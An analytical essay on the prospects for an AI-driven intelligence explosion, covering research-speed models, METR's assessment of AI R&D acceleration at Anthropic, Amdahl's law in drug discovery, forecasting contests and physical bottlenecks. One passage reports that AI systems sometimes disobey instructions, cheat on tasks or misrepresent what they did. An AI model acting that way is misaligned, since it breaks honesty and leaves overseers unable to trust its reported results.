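The disagreement is mostly about how large a useful experiment has to be. Chan and colleagues cite work by Whitfill and Wu that implies a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They may have to, because an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one. But researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI could discover better ways to do this. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed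 and say more data is needed to settle the question.

Many estimates use a formula that leaves out this problem. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that the speed of AI research might be roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, a hundred times as much labour on the same chips makes research about 13 times faster. Extra labour always speeds up research in a formula of this kind, so using one means assuming that scarce chips can slow the loop but never stop it. If researchers and experiments are instead needed in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, the extra labour would soon add almost nothing.

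Data could also be scarce. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028. In mathematics and coding, companies have partly overcome this shortage by training models on their own successful attempts. This method should suit AI research fairly well, since an AI agent can change some code, run it and see whether the score goes up.

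### More copies or better ones

The equation above counts researchers as if they were interchangeable, but they are not. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If researchers were interchangeable, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. The same mistake makes enough copies of a mediocre model look as good as an excellent one.

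Tadepalli's model, published in October, separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much research AI gets done per unit of computing on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, and progress then depends on how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

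Tadepalli's formula implies that the tasks AI cannot do limit how much it can speed up research. With the paper's value for how well one task can substitute for another, AI able to do half of all research tasks could raise research output at most about sixfold, however fast it ran. If AI could do 90% of tasks, the limit would be several hundredfold. The limit rises so steeply because people would move to the tasks that AI could not do.

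Tadepalli estimates how quickly capability is improving from METR's measurements of the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with 50% success. This length has doubled every four to seven months. The estimate for capability returns is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency returns, which correspond to *r*, is only 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both must be above 1 for an explosion, which occurs in 49% of simulations that draw from the uncertainty in each input.

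The 49% figure deserves little weight. Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether the need for them would prevent an explosion. Existing estimates of efficiency progress also differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress explode, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more reliable, since the return on efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations.

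How quickly growth accelerates also depends on how far the returns, *r*, are above 1. If *r* is 1.07 and the first doubling takes six months, the tenth still takes four months, so an explosion with *r* barely above 1 would look like ordinary steady growth for years.

### From more code to faster research

None of these models shows how much AI is already contributing, but the companies' own figures suggest that it is a great deal. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code that Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The 26% figure, from Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development, is a rough indicator at best because it rests on ratings by the company's own models.

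In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warned that the figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated in July how much research would gain from eight times as much code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8 times. This result hardly changes if code and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other. The gain is smaller if the new code is worth less, which may happen because AI writes more lines to do the same job, or because people use it to build things they would never have bothered with by hand, such as a tool for drawing a diagram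 of a project's tasks. Kwa settled on about 2.5 times, and noted that others at METR disagreed.

AI speeds up research by less than it speeds up researchers, because research also depends on chips. By Greenblatt's formula, multiplying labour by 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times faster. This may be why Anthropic wrote in April that AI was still "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress, even though its staff had reported in a March survey that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings.

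There are good reasons to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many programmers refused to join METR's later, larger trial with newer tools because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refused were probably the ones AI helped most, so the new results were unreliable and likely understated the speedup. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI tripled their speed but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

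### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes it in detail. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had a small team at Anthropic, equivalent to two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

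METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests on a single scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

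Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do. The tests are also running out of hard questions, which makes differences between the best models harder to measure.

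The scores of newer unreleased models make it much less plausible that AI ability jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and then returned to its old pace of improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could fit that explanation.

METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that things other than AI had probably helped in late 2025. The earlier arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is a reason for caution about this estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that scores on three measures began to rise two to three times as fast when these models arrived, though a fourth measure showed no acceleration. A new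 method invented by people can therefore greatly speed up progress, and if one arrived in the right year, its effect could be mistaken for that of automation.

Outsiders cannot check METR's reasons for attributing the speedup to AI, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Midway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

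The redactions weaken the report, but it is still useful. METR could say publicly that the hidden evidence mattered, and it had little to gain from backing a number its staff could not defend. It also disagreed with Anthropic in places. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". From figures in the private version of the same report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

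If the pace of AI progress has doubled, individual researchers must have sped up by far more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that training compute has kept growing at its usual rate, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about how much of this speedup AI caused. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimated speedup in labour to about ten times.

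Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which seems to support this. But Kwa's estimate in July was only 2.5, and four months is a short time for such a change. Part of the gap may come from AI's help with work other than coding, which Kwa left out. The rest depends heavily on METR's headline number. If that number is 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps imply that labour sped up only about threefold before any allowance for harder ideas. That is close to Kwa's estimate, and it would mean that the acceleration is real but much smaller.

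### How much AI can do alone

AI can already carry out some research projects from start to finish, rather than only speeding up a team's work. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that worked alone on an AI safety problem and found better solutions than human experts had. Another system came up with its own ideas, tested them and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. These projects are small compared with designing a leading model.

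The same paper reports that AI systems with high test scores do not always make people more productive at real work. It also reports that the systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. This is a nuisance when people are in charge, because somebody has to check the work. It would be much more serious if AI systems ran the research without people, since the next round of research would build on false results.

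All of this is consistent with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up. A researcher who can have a dozen ideas coded and tested in a day will make faster progress, even if the AI doing the coding would never have thought of the good one. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

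The first step from better AI to a changed world is therefore under way, at least at Anthropic, where AI is very probably speeding up AI progress by somewhere between a modest amount and a doubling. But people still choose what to work on and judge the results, and the company's computing power keeps growing, by about threefold a year according to Kwa. METR's result is evidence that AI helps research, but it doesn't show whether *r* is above 1 or whether the loop could sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips.

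It is harder to say how far AI is from fully automating research. By Tadepalli's formula, if AI did only the 26% of work that it led at Anthropic in August and gave no help with the rest, it could at most slightly more than double research output. AI does help with the rest, so the true limit is higher, but much still depends on the work that people lead. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The AI Futures Project uses a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which is reached only when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their SAR forecasts forward to 2027, mainly because of METR's report.

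The acceleration is also very recent. If METR is right, Anthropic made about one year more progress between October 2025 and October 2026 than it would have made at the old pace. That is a large change for an AI company, but a factory started in October 2025 might not have opened by the end of that period.

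## What thinking alone cannot supply

AI became expert at mathematics and programming before other fields largely because a computer can check the answers. Software can check a formal proof in minutes, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. When an attempt fails, the model can try again at once, without waiting for cells to grow or a metal part to wear out. Developers can use millions of these graded attempts to train the next model.

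Programming also leaves an unusually good record. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, points out that a program is text, so a model that reads code online is reading the finished work. For most other tasks, the internet holds only descriptions and advice. For example, it has plenty of strategy advice for the game Dominion, and Claude writes about the game better than it plays it. Reed asks how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed, and suspects that most kinds of work are like coding without the internet.

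Biology lacks quick ways to check results. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (December 2025) reported that AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because progress in biology depends on laboratory work. This dependence holds a project back less when more of the project's time goes to thinking.

### Amdahl's law and a new drug

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors would speed up computers less than people hoped, because part of most programs has to run one step after another. The same argument applies to any project in which some of the work gets faster and the rest does not. If a share *p* of the project's time is sped up *s* times, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

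**1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)**

As *s* grows, the term p/s shrinks towards zero and the overall speedup approaches 1 ÷ (1 − p). If thinking takes up half of a project, even infinitely fast thinking can only double its speed.

A new drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and only about one candidate in ten survives, according to prg-sh (2026), a web page about OpenAI's life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, with four for discovery and eight for clinical trials, so *p* is one third. This split is only an illustration, since it varies a great deal between drugs.

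| Speed of discovery | Total time | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 12 years | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 10 years | 1.2 |
| Ten times as fast | 8.4 years | 1.43 |
| A hundred times as fast | 8.04 years | 1.49 |
| Instant | 8 years | 1.5 |

Making discovery ten times faster saves 3.6 years. Making it instant would save less than five months more, so AI that achieves the tenfold speedup already provides almost all of the benefit.

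Amdahl's law limits how soon a drug can arrive, but not how many arrive. If better design raised the share of drug candidates that succeed in trials from one in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, though each would still take eight years to get through its trials.

The formula also assumes that the slow part stays the same, but better thinking might change it. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. That could save a lot of recruiting time, but it helps much less when doctors have to follow patients for five years to find out whether they live longer.

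### What AI has done in biology

In late November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models had usually done this work. A company called Onava made and tested the proteins.

In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 used the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins to design small proteins that would stick to them. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, compares this with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is loose, because success depends heavily on the target. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合*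 (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, reports that more than half of OpenAI's successes were against a single target, IL-17A, and only one was against TrkA.

OpenAI's models did much better when they started from existing antibodies. They redesigned the loops that six small antibodies use to grip their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. OpenAI's strongest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time in a computer-only test of designing a protein around a fixed structural feature, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. That result deserves less weight than the laboratory ones. OpenAI had written in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that such tests are often of limited value because a better score may not make a model more useful in the real world.

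An 11% success rate is usable at this stage. If every design had the same independent chance, a laboratory that tested 26 of them, all at the same time, would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that bound. Drug candidates succeed at a similar rate, about one in ten, but a failure there can waste years of work and expose patients to a treatment that doesn't help them.

Binding is also an early step. As oaoage explains, researchers still have to test whether a protein avoids sticking to the wrong things, stays stable, has the intended biological effect and is safe. A model can suggest which designs are likely to pass, but researchers have to make the protein and test it to find out. AI has therefore sped up what was already the quicker part of the work in the drug example.

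### Whether intelligence has diminishing returns

Some writers go further and argue that extra intelligence itself soon stops helping much. The economist Noah Smith collects several versions of this argument in the newsletter Noahpinion, including one from François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI abilities. In March 2026 Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compared increasing it to making a ball rounder, where each improvement matters less once the ball is nearly spherical.

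Predicting the tosses of a biased coin has such a bound. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time and nothing else about the toss is visible, the best strategy is to guess heads every time, which is right 60% of the time. Even a superintelligence could not improve on this simple strategy without a better view of the coin. Statisticians call the remaining 40% *irreducible error*.

Chollet accepts that machines will have more speed and memory than people, but thinks people can get most of those benefits from notebooks, computers and other tools. Smith had made a similar suggestion a year earlier. He wrote that talking to Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any fairly smart person on where to have lunch, perhaps because nobody can be much better than that at choosing lunch.

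Any problem with a fixed supply of data certainly has a limit on how well it can be solved, but that doesn't show how close people are to the limit. In chess, even the world champion was far from it in 1997, when a computer first beat him. An extra pawn would have been enough to put the human back ahead then. Computers can now give top players the equivalent of 2.4 pawns and still win, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*.

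The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith quotes, think chess is unusual. They expect AI to far surpass people at relatively few real-world tasks, because in many others much of the error is unavoidable and people already perform nearly as well as possible.

Clifford Sosin argues in *Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That* that a shortage of facts often limits progress. He describes human knowledge as sparse facts, with reasoning filling the gaps between them. In law, coding and mathematics, the rules are consistent, so a good reasoner can fill very large gaps. In biology, materials and economies, many parts interact in ways nobody can work out in advance, so even a smarter reasoner still has to run the experiment. Sébastien adds in *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality* that Sosin still expects AI to matter about as much as the Industrial Revolution,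 but doesn't expect an overnight singularity.

In some systems even excellent measurements soon lose their value. A system is *chaotic* if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If δ is the error in the first measurement, the error after time *t* is roughly δ × e^(λt), where λ measures how fast errors grow. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size Δ, which takes:

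**T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)**

When errors in a forecast grow exponentially, its range increases only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about twenty days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only twenty more. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* applies this limit to predictions by AI and quotes the meteorologist behind the "butterfly effect", who concluded that "precise, very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent".

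Chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting how the air will move, by repeatedly measuring the temperature and correcting for changes. An AI might likewise manage a chemical plant or a patient's treatment without forecasting either far ahead. But it would need good sensors and a way to act on their readings, which more intelligence would not supply.

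### Testing the claim on forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by *AI 2027* co-writer Scott Alexander, calls the forecasting prediction a "great test case". If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and stops there, the human level may be close to a limit in other fields too.

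The best evidence comes from live contests, in which nobody knows the answers yet. In tests on past events, a model may have seen the outcome in its training data or while searching the web. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, questions several claims that AI had beaten top forecasters.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has repeatedly matched a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals won by an average of only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The bots had lost by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. The professionals still did better individually, with four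 of the ten beating every bot and six finishing in the top ten, down from nine the season before.

A second contest, ForecastBench, has produced a similar but more debatable result. It compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the contest, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. But it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

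Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, and discussing questions together makes them more accurate. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair, especially since Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned teams. Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems may be copying prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price shows how likely they think an outcome is. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with those prices. As of August, no entrant, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price it was given, after a correction for the large number of entrants.

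As of December 2026, the prediction still holds, but barely. No live test shows AI clearly ahead of the best people. However, the bots closed a 20-point gap in about a year, and scores around the point where AI catches up look the same whether it is about to plateau or keep improving. Results from the next year or two should be much more informative.

Even if AI keeps improving, it might not become dramatically better at forecasting. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people. Using past improvements in forecasting and chess as rough guides, he estimates that when a market gives a 50% chance to something that will in fact happen, the best possible AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. He admits that these numbers are rough, but if they are about right, Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about whether AI will beat the best human forecasters and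 still be right that most forecasting error is irreducible.

AI can also make forecasting far more useful without making it more accurate. Alexander asked an AI system for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, now thinks that judgement matters less than he used to believe. People often rely on judgement because the full analysis would take too long, but an AI can do the analysis.

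### Getting more from each experiment

Even when knowledge has to come from experiments, a better thinker can choose better ones. Suppose one compound out of 1,024 has a useful effect and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time would take about ten years on average. If the researcher can test mixtures, each test can rule out half of the remaining compounds, and ten weeks are enough. With enough equipment, the researcher could test all 1,024 at once and finish in a week.

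Clever experimental design accounts for most of the time saved, and running tests in parallel accounts for the rest. But neither can produce an answer in less than a week unless somebody invents a faster test. Running tests in parallel also helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

Simulation can sometimes avoid the wait for real-world results, but only where people have already measured how the real system behaves, and much about living cells remains unmeasured. That is a harder problem than the impossibility of a perfect simulation, which few people need. Sosin is right that "the smallest object that can perfectly simulate the universe is the universe itself", but a simulation can be useful without being perfect.

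Some discoveries may need no new experiments. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), otherwise sceptical of fast forecasts, argues that much scientific knowledge goes unused because no person can read all the papers. An AI that had read them might notice that a drug compound which failed against one disease could work against another, or that someone in a different field had already solved a problem. The argument is good, though doctors would still want the compound tested on patients.

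Smith also thinks AI could bring large gains even if it never becomes much cleverer than one very clever person. He describes three ways this could happen:

- **Copies.** The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, which is falling, but companies can add AI workers by building more data centres. For physical tasks they would also need robots.
- **Tacit know-how.** Nobody can write down how the German company Zeiss makes its mirrors for chipmaking machines. Scaled up to the size of Germany, such a mirror would have no bump higher than a millimetre. The skill consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees. Smith imagines a firm fitting its plant with sensors and its workers with smart glasses, so that AI can find such tricks and suggest improvements.
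- **Patterns too complex for people.** Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of language without much success, and then AI learned to use language anyway. Smith thinks other things, such as plasma, turbulence or economies, may follow "cloud laws" that are too diffuse for a person to grasp but that AI could use.

The case for copies is the strongest, because companies already run AI this way. Acquiring tacit know-how depends more on the physical world. In Smith's example, many of the small experiments fail, so experiments at the plant have to continue, and nobody can run a thousand copies of a refinery overnight. Cloud laws are a guess. Language was also an unusually favourable case, because people had already written down an enormous amount of it. Nobody has a record of turbulence on anything like that scale.

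Dario Amodei took many of these limits into account in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asked about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much extra intelligence helps when other factors, such as the speed of experiments and the supply of data, also limit progress. He still expected AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

Amodei's tenfold speedup requires the slow part of the work to become much faster, as well as the thinking. By Amdahl's law, a project can become ten times faster only if at least 90% of its time can shrink. In the drug example, discovery takes only a third of the time. Even if it were instant, trials would have to fall from eight years to about 14 months, which is close to Amodei's hope that better drugs might shorten them to about a year.

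Amodei's claim covers biology as a whole, though, and many projects can run side by side. Ten times as many good experiments might produce ten times as many results a year, even if each took as long as before. The limit comes from discoveries that build on one another. If 50 years of progress contained a chain of ten discoveries, and each needed at least two years of experiments that could start only after the previous discovery, the chain would take at least 20 years however many laboratories joined in. Nobody knows how long the real chains are. Amodei's figure seems possible for laboratory discoveries but too optimistic for treatments available to patients.

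### Whether AI has to learn on the job

Reed's main argument is that AI, like people, mostly gets good at what it can practise, and that companies lack the data to let it practise most things. He is fairly confident, for example, that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine's war effort most. Models that learned from far fewer examples would help only where some examples existed. He therefore doubts that AI will quickly become superhuman at everything else from inside a data centre once it can automate AI research, as many forecasters assume.

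Simulated practice might fill the gap, but Reed sees two problems. First, the AI researchers would have trouble judging whether a new model had really improved at a task they did not yet understand. This happens even in coding, where the human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. The second problem, which Reed calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. What customers want becomes clear only when they choose, so the information needed for a simulation does not exist until a product is on sale.

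An AI that learned quickly enough on the job might get around both problems, since it could be deployed with little knowledge and learn the rest within days. Reed replies that its designers would still need a varied set of real problems to develop that ability. This is the weakest part of his case, because people learn new jobs with brains that evolved for other purposes, which shows that skill at learning can carry over to situations it did not develop in.

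Two results from 2026 suggest that general ability extends to more tasks than Reed expects. GPT-6, a general model, can design proteins that bind, and bots with no government experience nearly matched professional forecasters. But biologists had already spent decades recording protein structures, and forecasting questions have clear answers, often within months. Managing a company or running a hospital ward provides much less recorded data and far fewer clear, quick answers.

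If Reed is right, AI companies will have to put their systems to work in a field before those systems can become far better than people at it. *AI 2027* reverses this order, with superintelligence arriving inside data centres before AI has changed much outside them.

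## Building things: chips, power, factories and robots

Data centres are the most visible physical change AI has caused so far. They used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. The agency's November projection for 2030 was roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

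The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* reports that the world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. Data centres therefore used about 1.7% of the total, and their share should reach about 3% by 2030. Growth of this size matters a great deal to the places where it happens and to anyone trying to buy a transformer, but most people could live through it without noticing.

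The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected them to invest 75% more in 2026. Five of them now invest more than the whole world does in producing oil and natural gas. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its computers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times that of a nuclear power station. A one-gigawatt site therefore costs $40 billion to $50 billion. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. If they all ran at full power all year, they would use nearly as much electricity as all the world's data centres did in 2025.

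The agency's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, doubling about every 11 months. Physical infrastructure can evidently be built quickly when someone will pay for it. But data centres are a small part of the economy, and they take workers, metal and electricity from the rest of it. If every industry had to double at once, there would be no others to take these from.

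### Waiting for parts

A *bottleneck* is a necessary step or input that improves slowly and so limits the whole process. Data-centre builders face several at once. The IEA gives these delays:

| What the builders need | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| Transformers | Two to three years |
| Gas turbines | About five years |
| A connection to the grid | As long as five to ten years in many places |
| A new chip factory | About two years |
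| An end to the memory shortage | Until late 2027 at the earliest |

Bottlenecks can appear almost without warning. In 2025 the main shortage in the chip supply chain was in packaging, the last stage of production, which encloses a chip and connects it to power and cooling. Later that year high-end memory became the tighter limit. Leading AI systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. It takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte to make as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Manufacturers rushed to build factories, but until these open, the world can make enough memory for only about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year.

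Some developers have tried to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building gas-fired power stations next to their data centres. These stations need turbines, and turbine orders had already jumped 70% in 2025. The stations also need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, because its demand swings sharply and there is no other supply if a generator breaks down. About a fifth of these projects in the United States have begun clearing land or building. Local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

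Some of these delays come from backlogs rather than the time it takes to make something. A five-year wait for a turbine is mostly time spent behind other customers' orders, and manufacturers can shorten it by expanding. The IEA expects the physical limits to ease after 2030, but they are the main reason its forecast for 2030 has barely changed since 2025, even though investment has risen sharply.

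### The two chip loops

The software feedback loop runs on existing chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two more loops, one that would improve the chips and one that would produce more of them. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. Existing factories then produce better chips, which can run more AI researchers. In the chip-production loop, robots also mine the materials and build and run the factories.

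The table below gives Forethought's rough guesses about each loop. The third column is the chance that progress would speed up once AI did all the work, if nobody regulated it or otherwise got in the way. The last column is how much the loop could multiply useful computing before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of speeding up | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about three months) | 50% | A trillion times |
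| Chip technology | Fitting new designs into factories and printing the chips (many months) | 65% | A million times |
| Chip production | Building factories (years) | 80% | A hundred thousand times, using energy on Earth |

The slower feedback loops have higher returns. Historically, each doubling of research on computer hardware has coincided with about five doublings of the computing a dollar buys, while Forethought's estimate for software is 1.2. The hardware figure counts laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, so adding AI researchers alone would achieve less. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, as long as materials hold out, and any improvement in the robots raises the return further.

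An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen if the software loop stalled, but its speed would depend on factories. If each round took two years and doubled the number of chips, there would be five rounds in a decade and 32 times as many chips at the end. A company could complete 40 three-month training runs, one after another, in the same decade.

The chip loops will probably start later as well. An AI company can train models on records of its own researchers' work, but chip engineers work elsewhere and pass on much of their knowledge from master to apprentice. They also have to test their ideas on physical equipment. Chip production would be the last of the three to run without people, because it involves almost every kind of manual work, from mining to installing precision machines.

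### The industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar applied the same reasoning to all of industry, not only chips, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. An *industrial explosion* is rapidly accelerating growth in physical production once machines can build more machines with little human labour. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to happen in three stages.

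In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A builder or machine operator might wear a camera and microphone while an AI system watches and gives advice, and other AI systems would reorganise the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains. Individual workers become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Firms become about three times as productive, because the top firms already have that lead over the average one. The number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over. The product is 12, which they round to about 10. A version of *The Industrial Explosion* posted for discussion says this could happen within a few years.

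A tenfold increase looks too high. The best firms are ahead partly because they employ the best workers, so the first two gains overlap. They may also have better machines, which advice through an earpiece cannot supply. Doubling the number of manual workers doubles output only if equipment and steel also double. AI direction could still raise output considerably. It needs no progress in robotics, so it could begin soon after AI can manage a factory well, provided workers agree to have a machine watch them all day.

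The second stage starts when robots can do the manual work too, including the work of making robots. No single machine has to copy itself. A network of factories, mines and power stations only has to be able to produce all of its own parts. Growth then depends on the *doubling time*, which is how long the number of robots takes to double. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that self-copying robots would start at around one year, and they get there in two ways:

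- **From factories.** American manufacturers produce roughly half the value of their buildings and machines each year. If all of that were more buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster.
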